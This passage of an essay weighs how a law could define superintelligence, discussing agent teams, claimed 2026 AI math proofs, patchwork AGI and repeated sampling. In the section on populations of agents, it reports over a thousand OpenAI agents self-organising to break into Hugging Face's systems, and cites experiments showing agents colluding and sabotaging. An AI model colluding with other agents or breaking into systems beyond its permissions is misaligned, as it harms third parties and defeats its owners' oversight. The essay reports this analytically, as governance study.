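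The agents also had a good starting point. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had already built singularities by combining infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow, but the outside force in their construction was not smooth enough to meet the prize's terms.

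It is hard to tell how much of the result came from the number of agents. OpenAI used a new model that was much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and replaced it with a further trained version during the project. The company did not report how one agent, or 100, would have done on the same problem. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had meanwhile solved a version of the Euler problem with help from several AI models, so a huge team was clearly not the only route to results of this kind. (Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI might have benefited from their unpublished work, while OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw it.)

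Cost would have been a minor obstacle for anyone with access to the model. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated it at several million dollars, Quanta reports. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

The two Fermat runs come closer to a comparison of team sizes. The original project took dozens of agents 11 days, while the later team of 1,000 took 28.7 hours, which is about nine times faster. But the later team also needed only a third as many tokens, so it produced only three times as many tokens per hour. The remaining factor of three came from having less to write. The larger team used a newer model and began with 47 lemmas that the first team had proved, either of which could explain why it needed fewer tokens. A researcher also gave the first team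 occasional directions, whereas the second received only its initial instructions and 19 automatic reminders of the time.

Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, took on an even longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

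The agents began with a blueprint of the proof. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 human contributors, so this was a collective of people and machines. Besides translating the proof into Lean, the project found 34 noteworthy places where the published record needed repair. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and the final proof avoids that problem by a different route.

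However, formalisation is not discovery. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, thinks Anthropic's proof shows a lot about what formalisation can now do but nothing about mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Only the Navier–Stokes team settled a major open question.

These teams worked at a scale and speed that no group of mathematicians has matched. That does not make them collective superintelligences in Bostrom's sense, which requires a system to far outperform any existing one across many very general domains. Mathematics is one domain, and it suits large teams unusually well because problems split into lemmas and software can check the answers.

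### When more agents help and when they hurt

To measure the effect of teamwork itself, a researcher has to compare a team with a single agent that has the same resources. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this with 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and computing budget. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

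- In an independent team, agents work alone and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out the work and reviews what comes back.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets agents exchange some messages directly.

The results varied enormously between tasks:

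| Task | Best team, compared with one agent | Worst team, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | +6% | −11% |
| Computer administration | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis suited teams because agents could investigate different sources at the same time. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent that had to make a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third craft the wall, although the first two tasks did not need separate agents. Communicating with each other used computation that the agents could have spent on the problem.

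Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Better models won't necessarily make teams matter less, because developers who have them also attempt harder problems, on which a single agent will again fail most of the time. Navier–Stokes was presumably such a problem.

Kim and colleagues found that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused. When the researchers counted failed tasks instead, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The general lesson that somebody should check the work before merging it still seems sound.

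The study is a better guide to efficiency than to the greatest power a team could reach. Because the computing budget was fixed, each member of a team had less computation than a single agent did. A developer who wanted a superintelligence would buy more. The models are more than a year old, and the researchers tested only 20 examples of each software and administration task per configuration. Their statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in performance, though it correctly predicts the best team structure in 87% of new cases.

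A later paper, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), examined teams of agents building web applications. As the teams grew, the tokens used per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose. This finding concerns only token use, so a team of 80 might still finish sooner or build something better. Even so, the contrast with 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes suggests that the best team size depends heavily on the job.

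Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools, making a clear request and getting a clear result. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no hierarchy, and the experiments produced collusion and sabotage as well as ordinary coordination failures. Anthropic's 1,000-agent team had a single lead, so it avoided this harder kind of cooperation. A large population of agents that belong to different people could not avoid it so easily.

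### Patchwork AGI

Each of the teams above had a single owner who knew it was building a team. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider what might happen without such an owner. Their "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that AGI, here meaning the ability to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has that ability alone. The idea builds on Eric Drexler's earlier proposal that very powerful AI could take the form of many limited services.

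The argument starts from the uneven skills of AI systems. One agent may be good at legal research and another at running code, and each may have access to data or tools that the other lacks. If agents can find one another, describe what they need and pay for it, an agent can pass on the parts of a task that it cannot do itself. Developers have already published standards for this communication, such as the Agent2Agent protocol. The argument concludes that the network can do more kinds of work as more agents join, and eventually nearly all kinds.

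Tomašev and colleagues think economic incentives favour a patchwork of agents. The most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper or more specialised ones and need a way to combine them. How soon a patchwork could emerge therefore depends partly on the cost of connecting agents and letting them take over human work.

The change could be gradual, or sudden if somebody released a much better orchestrator. The network might not have a central orchestrator. It could also include people, and Tomašev and colleagues would still call it a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set its own objectives and hired humans only for narrow tasks such as physical work.

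Such a network might cross the threshold unnoticed, because there would be no new model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. Monitors could track the hardest tasks these groups complete and how often new partnerships lead to new abilities. They could also look for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

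The hypothesis was more persuasive as a prediction about AGI when it appeared in December 2025. Tomašev and colleagues pointed out that most models could not complete software tasks that would take a person more than three hours, but agents have since become much better at long projects. A model that can do more by itself has less need for a network. Kim and colleagues give another reason for doubt. They found that even agents that share an owner and an orchestrator can lose more from communication than they gain. Agents with different owners would also have to deal with fraud and secrecy.

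But a network could still matter after single agents become general. Millions of general agents trading with one another might achieve things far beyond any one of them, as human economies do, and the concern would then be superintelligence. Each owner could truthfully say that it ran only a few unremarkable agents. A ban aimed at developers would have no obvious target, so it would be very important whether a statute could treat the whole network as one system.

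A population can also organise itself against its owner's intentions. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that in July 2026, over a thousand OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently found one another, organised themselves and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer may therefore believe it is running separate copies when it is running a collective.

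### Whether firms and states are already superintelligent

Large groups of ordinary minds have existed for a long time, which raises the question of whether collective superintelligence is new. A company can design and build a modern airliner, which no individual could do, and a state can run a tax system, a space programme and an army at the same time. Tomašev and colleagues compare a network of agents to a research institution, which can solve problems that no single polymath could. They also cite philosophical work according to which a group can have beliefs and motives that differ from those of its members.

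If such organisations are superintelligent, then people have lived alongside superintelligence for centuries, which suggests it may be less dangerous than it sounds. A law against collective superintelligence might then also accidentally ban large companies.

Bostrom's definition avoids the second problem by requiring a superintelligence to vastly outperform every cognitive system that now exists. No existing company can meet that requirement, because it would have to outperform itself. This answer is a little too easy, though, because a critic could reply that Bostrom has merely defined the word to exclude companies.

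Human organisations are surprisingly bad at thinking as a unit. *Superintelligence 5* notes that companies, governments and academic fields react slowly compared with their members. If someone steals chewing gum from the retailer Target, an employee can respond at once, but this uses only the employee's intelligence. The company as a whole contributes only through procedures it developed months or years earlier. An organisation can therefore be much better than any individual at planning its shops, but no quicker than one person at handling a surprise.

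Much of this slowness comes from the way people communicate. If each manager can supervise ten people, an organisation with 100,000 workers needs five levels of management, and information can be lost or distorted at every level. In Anthropic's Fermat experiment, one lead agent had 999 helpers directly below it. Tomašev and colleagues list several such advantages: agents can exchange information very quickly, a coordinator can deal with every member directly, and members that are copies of the same model are less likely to work against each other.

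AI collectives have their own limits. Kim and colleagues describe a "coordination tax" that arises because agents have to compress what they know into messages and lose some of it. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) suggests that groups of agents, like firms, can have diseconomies as well as economies of scale, including the growing cost of maintaining a larger system. So a population of half a million agents may well have something like bureaucracy, though it would work much faster and keep better records.

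One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* argued that science suffers mainly from a shortage of attention. Scientists can read only so many papers and focus on a few well-known authors, so most results go almost unnoticed. The commenter thought that fixing such organisational problems would have effects similar to a sudden leap in machine intelligence. This is probably an exaggeration because, as another participant pointed out, if organisation were the only bottleneck, shrinking science to its size in the 1700s would do little harm, which is very hard to believe. But if the commenter is even partly right, agents that can search everything their colleagues have written might gain a lot from better organisation, even without new members.

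The comparison with firms is also less reassuring than it seems, because companies and states depend on people who can refuse orders. An organisation that replaced those people with agents would keep its money, contracts and legal rights but lose an important check on how it uses them. There would be no clear point at which it changed from a human organisation with good software into an AI collective with a few human shareholders. A law that exempted ordinary companies would therefore have to specify how much of the thinking their human members must still do.

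## Quality: a single system that thinks better than any human or team

Speed and collective superintelligence both start from minds of ordinary human ability. A quality superintelligence would be a better mind, but there is no unit for measuring how much better. It is easy to say what ten times the speed or ten times the members would mean, but, as *Superintelligence 5* points out, it is not obvious how to multiply the quality of a mind.

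### What "better" could mean

A mind could improve on ours by having a larger working memory, the set of things it can keep in mind at once. Psychologists usually put the human limit at about four items. Four items form six pairs, while 400 form 79,800, so a mind that could hold 400 would notice many connections that people find only by luck or by taking a lot of notes.

A superintelligence could also have better concepts than humans do. Somebody who knows only Roman numerals will struggle to multiply 1,947 by 386, but a child who has learned place value can do it in a minute or two. The child is no cleverer but has a notation that makes multiplication easier. A superintelligence might have concepts that similarly simplify problems in biology or economics that now look hopeless.

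Better judgement about what to try may matter most of all. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a mind sees *b* plausible options at each one, which gives *b*²⁰ possible sequences. Suppose also that testing a sequence takes a person one second, and that nothing reveals a mistake until the end. The table compares one person with the speed case from earlier, which had 10,000 copies at 50 times human speed:

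| Plausible options at each step | One person tests every sequence in | 10,000 copies at 50 times human speed take |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 days | 2 seconds |
| 3 | 110 years | 2 hours |
| 5 | 3 million years | 6 years |
| 10 | 3 trillion years | 6 million years |

A mind that can narrow ten options to two finishes in 12 days at human speed, while the 10,000 fast copies without that judgement need six million years. Real problems are easier, since a wrong turn usually becomes apparent before the end. But the example shows how good judgement could be worth more than an enormous amount of labour.

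Finally, a mind could have skills that people lack altogether. People recognise a face at a glance without knowing how they do it. A machine might see just as directly how a change to one gene will affect a cell, or where a million-line program will fail.

### Animals and people with specific deficits

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* illustrates the idea by comparing people with other animals, which lack complex language, make only simple tools and plan poorly for the distant future. He argues that neither speed nor numbers can fully explain the gap. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than human brains, and ants live in large, orderly societies. Much of the human advantage must therefore come from the way our brains are built. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above us as we are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

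Bostrom also draws a comparison with people who lack one particular ability. Someone with congenital amusia cannot hum or recognise a simple tune but is normal in most other respects. Some autistic people find social situations very hard to read but think well about other things. Bostrom infers that some of ordinary adults' talents depend on specialised brain circuits as well as general brainpower. If so, there could be other valuable talents that no human has the circuits for.

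The animal comparison shows that the design of a mind can matter a great deal, but the gap between chimpanzees and humans is little guide to how much more intelligent than humans a mind could be. The elephant is an awkward example, because most of its neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly controls movement. Some of the human advantage is also cultural. Bostrom replies that even small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have highly developed language and reasoning, but those bands inherit a culture too.

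The deficits show that a mind can lose one skill and keep the rest, but not that adding a new skill would bring great power. People can also work around many deficits. Somebody with amusia could identify a melody, though very slowly, by measuring its frequencies and comparing them with a score.

### Deutsch's objection

The physicist David Deutsch thinks all such gaps are of this kind. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind can understand.

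The argument compares minds to computers. A pocket calculator cannot run a spreadsheet however long it has, but an ordinary laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory. Once a machine is universal in this sense, no higher kind of machine exists. If thinking is a form of computation, a person with enough time and paper can carry out any thinking that a machine can. A machine could therefore surpass people only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with technology. On this view, dogs are like the calculator and humans are like the laptop, so no further step like the one from dog to human is possible.

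One weak point in Deutsch's argument is the move from carrying out a computation to understanding it. A clerk who ran a superintelligence by hand, one instruction at a time, might have no idea what it was thinking about. (The philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment is based on a similar point.) The argument depends on the stronger claim that the clerk could also come to understand the ideas. The success of science is some evidence for this, but people would probably not notice an explanation they could not form.

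Even if Deutsch is right in principle, a task that is possible for a human mind can still take far longer than that person, or their civilisation, has. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token needs about 2 trillion operations to generate one. A clerk who did one operation per second, without sleep, would take about 63,000 years to produce that token.

This is enough to defend the quality form as *Superintelligence 5* describes it, because the guide refers to tasks that humans cannot do "in practice". People can learn good judgement and good concepts, and Deutsch could reply that these are just knowledge. But a machine that has the knowledge first may be able to use it for several months, or for the length of a war, before people learn it.

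*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay, distinguishes three things that Bostrom means by intelligence: the ability to do most of the cognitive tasks humans do, a single measurable quantity like IQ, and skill at prediction and planning. If intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, there may be no single quantity that a machine could have more of. A reader replied that a machine could improve several abilities at once, and that a few features of the mind might account for nearly all of our reasoning. The reply seems right, but a legislator still has to decide what to do about a machine that is brilliant at mathematics and mediocre at persuasion, and the phrase "qualitatively smarter" doesn't settle that.

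### What a ban should do if Deutsch is right

If Deutsch is right, a law against machines that are superior to humans in kind prohibits nothing, because no such machine can exist. A developer could make this defence in court and find respectable experts to support it.

The danger would then come from speed, memory and numbers, which all depend on hardware. That would strengthen the case for input ceilings, but they still wouldn't be sufficient, because a machine with better methods would get more out of the same chips, just as two people with similar brains can differ greatly in what they know how to do.

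Both sides of the dispute accept that a machine might do in a week what would take people a thousand years, so a law can refer to the result and the time taken without making any claim about kinds of mind.

### Hundreds of proofs from single prompts

The results of 2026 give some idea of how good a single system has become, provided they came from a single system. If a developer makes a thousand attempts and publishes the best one, the achievement partly reflects the number of attempts.

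In October, a month after its 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with results on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. OpenAI said most of them came from a single agent given a single prompt (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). By its own count, the manuscripts fully solve 63% of the problems and solve special cases of another 27% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

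According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to 1 million to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000, which is too little computation for another team of 10,000 agents. At the human pace used earlier, those tokens amount to four days to four months of thought. Specialists had presumably spent far longer on many of these problems.

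There could still be some hidden parallelism:

- Three hours of ChatGPT Pro is an amount of computation, not a time on a clock. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in 2025, it described the Pro version as using parallel computation, so a "single agent" may follow several lines of thought at once.
- OpenAI's announcement gives the average computation per result but not the number of attempts at each problem. If the average leaves out failed attempts, the real cost could be much higher.
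- The model had about 4,000 problems to try and got somewhere with 9% of them. That is very impressive, but the successes are the problems that happened to suit it.

A model can be much more likely to solve a problem if it gets many attempts. Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* describes a model that made 11 independent attempts at a problem in arithmetic geometry and got the right answer once. At that rate, 50 attempts would have a 99% chance of producing at least one right answer, and someone who saw only the right answer could not tell how many attempts the model had made.

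Even so, brute repetition is probably not the main explanation for OpenAI's results. Many quick guesses might turn up a counterexample, but Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372. Most of the manuscripts contain general proofs, which require a long series of correct steps. And if the model had used 20 million tokens on each of the 4,000 problems, the total would be 80 billion, less than the 130 billion that OpenAI's agents generated on Navier–Stokes alone.

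The most famous result is also the one that fits the single-prompt description least well. The Riemann zeta function is a mathematical function whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis places all the zeros that matter on the centre line of a vertical strip. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin, narrowing sliver at the edge. The model proved that there are none in the outer eighth on either side, and a computer has checked the proof. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported. (An AI-assisted proof of the full hypothesis followed in November.)

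But OpenAI notes that the zeta result did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that the result needed far more than three hours of computation. Either one system thinking for a very long time or many systems could have produced it, so it is poor evidence for any particular form of superintelligence.

Some of the other manuscripts depend on each other. In 1970, mathematicians completed a proof that no algorithm can tell, for every equation of a certain type, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. One of OpenAI's manuscripts takes up the same question for fractions. Nobody had found a way to define the whole numbers within the fractions that would extend the old proof, and the model found a proof that doesn't need such a definition. This looks like a good example of better judgement about what to try. However, the proof uses two other new results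 from the same release. Each result may have come from a single agent, but together they resemble the work of a small research group whose members read one another's papers.

It is less clear whether the model has better concepts than mathematicians do. Scientific American, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), expected mathematicians to need months to decide whether the proofs contain important new ideas or mostly combine existing techniques. The zeta paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. By human standards, that would be modestly novel. Still, if nobody else saw in decades that the methods could be combined, the distinction between a new idea and a clever combination may not matter much, and certainly not to a government worried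 about what such a system could do with existing knowledge of weapons.

### An algorithm that few people expected

A computer science result from the same month is more surprising in one respect, because it went against what many researchers had assumed. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions can all be true at once, where each condition involves up to three true-or-false variables. With *n* variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations to check. Researchers had found methods faster than checking them all, but the time needed still grew exponentially, and according to the Exponential Time Hypothesis it always would. A large body of work on the difficulty of other problems relied on this hypothesis.

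Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis, as did separate work by OpenAI. The notation in the title means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. If the exponent were the square root of *n*, for example, a problem with 100 variables would take about 2¹⁰ steps, or roughly a thousand, instead of 2¹⁰⁰, which is about 10³⁰. (This illustrates the notation and is not the algorithm's actual running time.)

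An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on October 16 with no human input. That rules out the kind of steering that OpenAI's staff gave the Navier–Stokes agents, but many copies of the model may still have been working on the problem. If the model found the algorithm in one attempt or a handful, this is among the best evidence yet of superior quality in a single system. If it took thousands of attempts, with software to discard the failures, much of the success was due to the number of attempts.

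Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). This gives Deutsch some support, because people had failed to find the idea for decades but had little trouble understanding it once it existed. A system can therefore be better than people at discovering ideas without being better at understanding them. Discovery matters more for a ban, because a system can act on an idea before anybody else has seen it.

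### Choosing experiments

Mathematical results show what a model found, but not how well it chose what to try. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures that choice more directly. Models and 24 human experts worked on eight open-ended AI research tasks. They designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so programming skill made little difference.

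Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempt on each task. This is a demanding comparison, because using the best attempt gives the humans the benefit of selection. The measure also limits one kind of hidden parallelism, since a model that ran many experiments at once and kept the best would use more compute and be less efficient. But it may not count the effort of considering many plans before running anything, because thinking is presumably separate from experimental compute.

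A factor of 2.3 is a real advantage in quality, but much smaller than the gap between a human and a chimpanzee. A laboratory with human researchers could make up for it by buying 2.3 times as many chips. Jaffe and Sherburn found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued for another year, the factor would be about 37. The trend is less than a year old and covers only eight tasks, so relying on it would be unwise. Still, it suggests that a regulator who tested a model's judgement once a year could have badly outdated results.

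### Why quality is the hardest form to recognise

A regulator can look for speed and collective superintelligence by counting chips, copies and tokens, but these counts reveal much less about quality superintelligence. Leech and colleagues estimate that solving an open problem in mathematics costs at most about $1,000 of computation. That amount would be invisible among the ordinary traffic of a large AI company, so the regulator would have to test the model itself.

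Tests may not distinguish a model that matches the best human experts from one that is far better, because people write the tests and normally have to know the answers. If the experts can answer every question correctly, both models may score 100%. If 5% of the experts' answers are wrong, the better model may score only 95%, because the examiners will mark its correct answers to those questions as wrong.

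A test of this kind could also miss the ability. *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom as saying that a quality superintelligence can do things that humans cannot, without necessarily being better or faster at the things they can. A machine could be average at law, medicine and programming and still have one talent that no person has, which professional examinations would not reveal. Laws that depend on whether a system can "match or exceed" humans across a list of ordinary tasks have the same problem.

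Checking a proof is hard even when someone already has a solution. In February 2026, OpenAI attempted First Proof, a set of ten research problems that the people who set them had already solved. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company first thought its model's proof for the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after the official commentary came out and other people analysed the attempt. Without a human solution for comparison, the error might have gone unnoticed for longer.

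Examiners could use open problems instead, and the 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave its model were in effect such a test. But such tests work only where software can check the answers, as it can in much of mathematics. An evaluator who reads a machine's unfamiliar military strategy, or its plan to manipulate an election, may be unable to tell whether it is brilliant or bad until somebody carries it out.

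Open problems have other disadvantages as a test. A failure shows very little, because the problem may be impossible or the model may have needed more time. Each problem works only once, since later models can learn the published solution. Nobody knows in advance which problems would reveal a dangerous ability. Before October 2026, an examiner could easily have chosen 20 famous problems, seen the model fail at all of them, and concluded that it was no better than a good mathematician. If the model had an independent 9% chance of solving each problem, it would fail all 20 about 15% of the time.

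Outsiders also depend on the developer to run such tests and report the results. The model behind the October manuscripts was internal, so other researchers could read its proofs but not examine the model. TechSpot reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI declined, saying it needs to keep evaluating its internal models to develop tools for science. The mathematicians have good reasons for the request, but if every company agreed to it, a regulator would lose one of the few ways to find out that a single unreleased system had become better than any human team.

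## How far one form can replace or produce another

A ban on quality superintelligence alone might be enough if no number of fast copies or teams of agents could do a better mind's work (replacement) or build one (production). These are separate questions, and production also covers whether one form can create another more generally.

Chess shows how one form can produce another without being able to replace it. No number of IBM's engineers playing as a team could have beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but a small group of them built Deep Blue, the computer that beat him in 1997.

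*Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well, because it can work through the parts of a task in turn without sending messages. Groups often benefit from members with different knowledge and approaches, but the guide points out that a fast mind could also vary its approach over time. A collective can't always replace a fast mind, because adding workers doesn't speed up steps that must be done in order (Amdahl's law). A mind of higher quality is harder for either to replace.

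### Trying the same problem many times

The simplest substitute for a better mind is an ordinary one that tries again and again, which researchers call repeated sampling. Suppose that each try at a problem succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others. All *k* tries then fail with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

If *q* is 0.001, a single try is nearly hopeless, but 1,000 tries succeed about 63% of the time and 3,000 tries about 95% of the time. If *q* is 0, the formula gives 1 − 1ᵏ, which is 0 for any number of tries. The table includes 500,000 tries, one for each agent in the collective case:

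| Chance of success per try | Chance with 1,000 tries | Chance with 500,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Practically 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 39% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.05% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A language model's *q* is almost never exactly zero, since even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct proof. But it can be so small that a regulator can treat it as zero. For example, if a model picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, its chance of producing one particular 100-token answer would be 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰.

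Repeated sampling also requires a way to recognise the right answer. With *q* at 0.001, a thousand tries produce about one right answer and 999 wrong ones. Taking the most common answer won't help, because the right one appears only about once. A checker that wrongly accepts 1% of wrong answers passes about ten of them for each right one. Repeated sampling is therefore a good substitute for quality in formal mathematics, where checkers such as Lean make practically no mistakes, but a poor one in military strategy, where answers are much harder to check.

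Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured the effect of repeated tries on SWE-bench Lite, a set of problems from real software projects. An open model from DeepSeek solved 15.9% of the problems with one try each and 56% with 250. The second result beat the best system at the time, which solved 43% with a single try. The researchers also found that the share of problems solved often rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of tries. These gains carry over directly to practical performance where software can check the answers, as in coding and formal proofs.

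The same figures show the limits of the method. If every problem had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each try, 250 tries would have solved practically all of them, but the model still failed on 44%. A problem with a 1% chance per try would have been solved within 250 tries 92% of the time, so for most of the remaining problems the chance must have been well below 1%. The model may have been unable to solve some of them with any number of tries.

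### Exchange rates between training and inference

A developer can get better answers by training a model for longer or by letting it compute for longer on each question. Several researchers have measured how much of one makes up for a lack of the other.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained many versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns a game by playing against itself, to play Hex on boards of different sizes. AlphaZero considers possible continuations before each move, so it plays better if it can search for longer. Jones found that each tenfold increase in training compute let the program play equally well with about a tenth of the compute during play.

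Villalobos and Atkinson studied the trade-off more broadly in 2023. Their rule of thumb, quoted in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, is that each technique for trading training compute against inference compute can cut one of them by about a factor of ten, though the savings vary widely by technique and domain. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a developer would typically have to use 10 to 100 times as much inference compute to cut training compute by a factor of ten.

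MIRI also reports a similar rate for language models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. One model needed about 111,000 tokens to score 70%, while a model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, drawing on Jones and on Villalobos and Atkinson, reports that increasing inference tenfold often improves performance as much as increasing pre-training (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) by a factor of 3 to 10.

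If the low end of that range held at any scale, half a million copies working on one problem would perform like a single model with about 700 times the training compute. But half a million is nearly six orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI says the trade-off works only within a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude, outside which returns diminish.

Within the span, training and copying reinforce each other. In Epoch AI's example, a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model and the same amount to run it. The developer can double its output by running twice as many copies, or by doubling the training compute so that each copy gets more done. On the same assumptions, doing both would quadruple the output. If the law limited one kind of compute, a developer would therefore have a strong reason to buy more of the other.

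*When Agents Slow Down* (September 2026) offers a way to judge whether an agent uses extra compute better than plain repetition would. It rates results on the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. The paper states that plain repetition, or independent sampling, gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in compute, whatever the task.

If one player submits the best of 10 samples and the other submits a single sample from the same model, all 11 samples are equally likely to be the best overall. The first player therefore wins 10 times out of 11, which corresponds to a lead of 400 Elo points. An agent that gains more than 400 points per tenfold increase must be doing more than trying again, such as building on its earlier work. An agent that gains less would do better to start afresh each time and submit its best attempt.

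But a model's Elo score can rise even if the model has not overcome its limits. If all its samples are mediocre, the best of 10,000 will nearly always beat the best of 1,000, but it may be only slightly better.

### Whether training adds anything that sampling lacks

If repeated sampling could reproduce everything that training adds, the difference between quality and numbers would mostly be a matter of how much computing each requires. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that repeated sampling came surprisingly close to doing this for one important kind of reinforcement learning. In it, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, software marks them, and the training makes successful attempts more likely.

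Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They counted a problem as solved if any of a set number of tries was right. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models, which lacked this training, overtook them within tens or hundreds of tries. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 tries than its trained version did.

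During one model's training, the share of problems it solved on the first try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it could solve in 256 tries fell. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly everything the trained model could.

Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to questions the models rarely got right. On one test, the base model had answered 25 such questions, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning.

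This training seems to have made the models more reliable without giving them new abilities. A trained model can solve on its first try problems that the base model needs many tries to solve, so part of what looks like superior quality comes from repeated attempts that the developer ran during training.

The finding may not extend to today's best models. Yue and colleagues mostly tested models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and they left open whether a model given much more reinforcement learning would eventually overtake its base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite view, as its title indicates. A curriculum, which controls the order of the problems, could plausibly help. A model that never solves a hard problem has no successes to learn from, but practice on easier problems may raise *q* above zero on the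 hard one.

The single-prompt results of October 2026 are not conclusive, because OpenAI's model may also have been built on a much better base model. Still, the models Yue and colleagues tested seem very unlikely to have found those proofs in any practical number of tries.

Quality superintelligence can also fail to replace the speed and collective forms. One brilliant mind at human speed cannot answer a million customers a day or check 500,000 software packages in a week. But a developer with one such mind can copy it, and would then have the other two forms as well.

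### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom uses the terms "direct reach" and "indirect reach" to separate replacement from production. According to *Superintelligence 5*, the three forms differ in direct reach because they are especially good at different tasks. Their indirect reach is the same because each could eventually lead to the others and do their tasks through them.

"Ultimately" could mean a week or a century, and a legislator needs to know which. The steps between the forms are far from equal:

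| Starting form | New form | What a developer needs | New training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Collective | Orchestration software | No |
| Collective | Speed | Faster chips or better software for running the model | Usually not |
| Speed or collective | Quality | New research and a training run, or training on the group's output | Yes |
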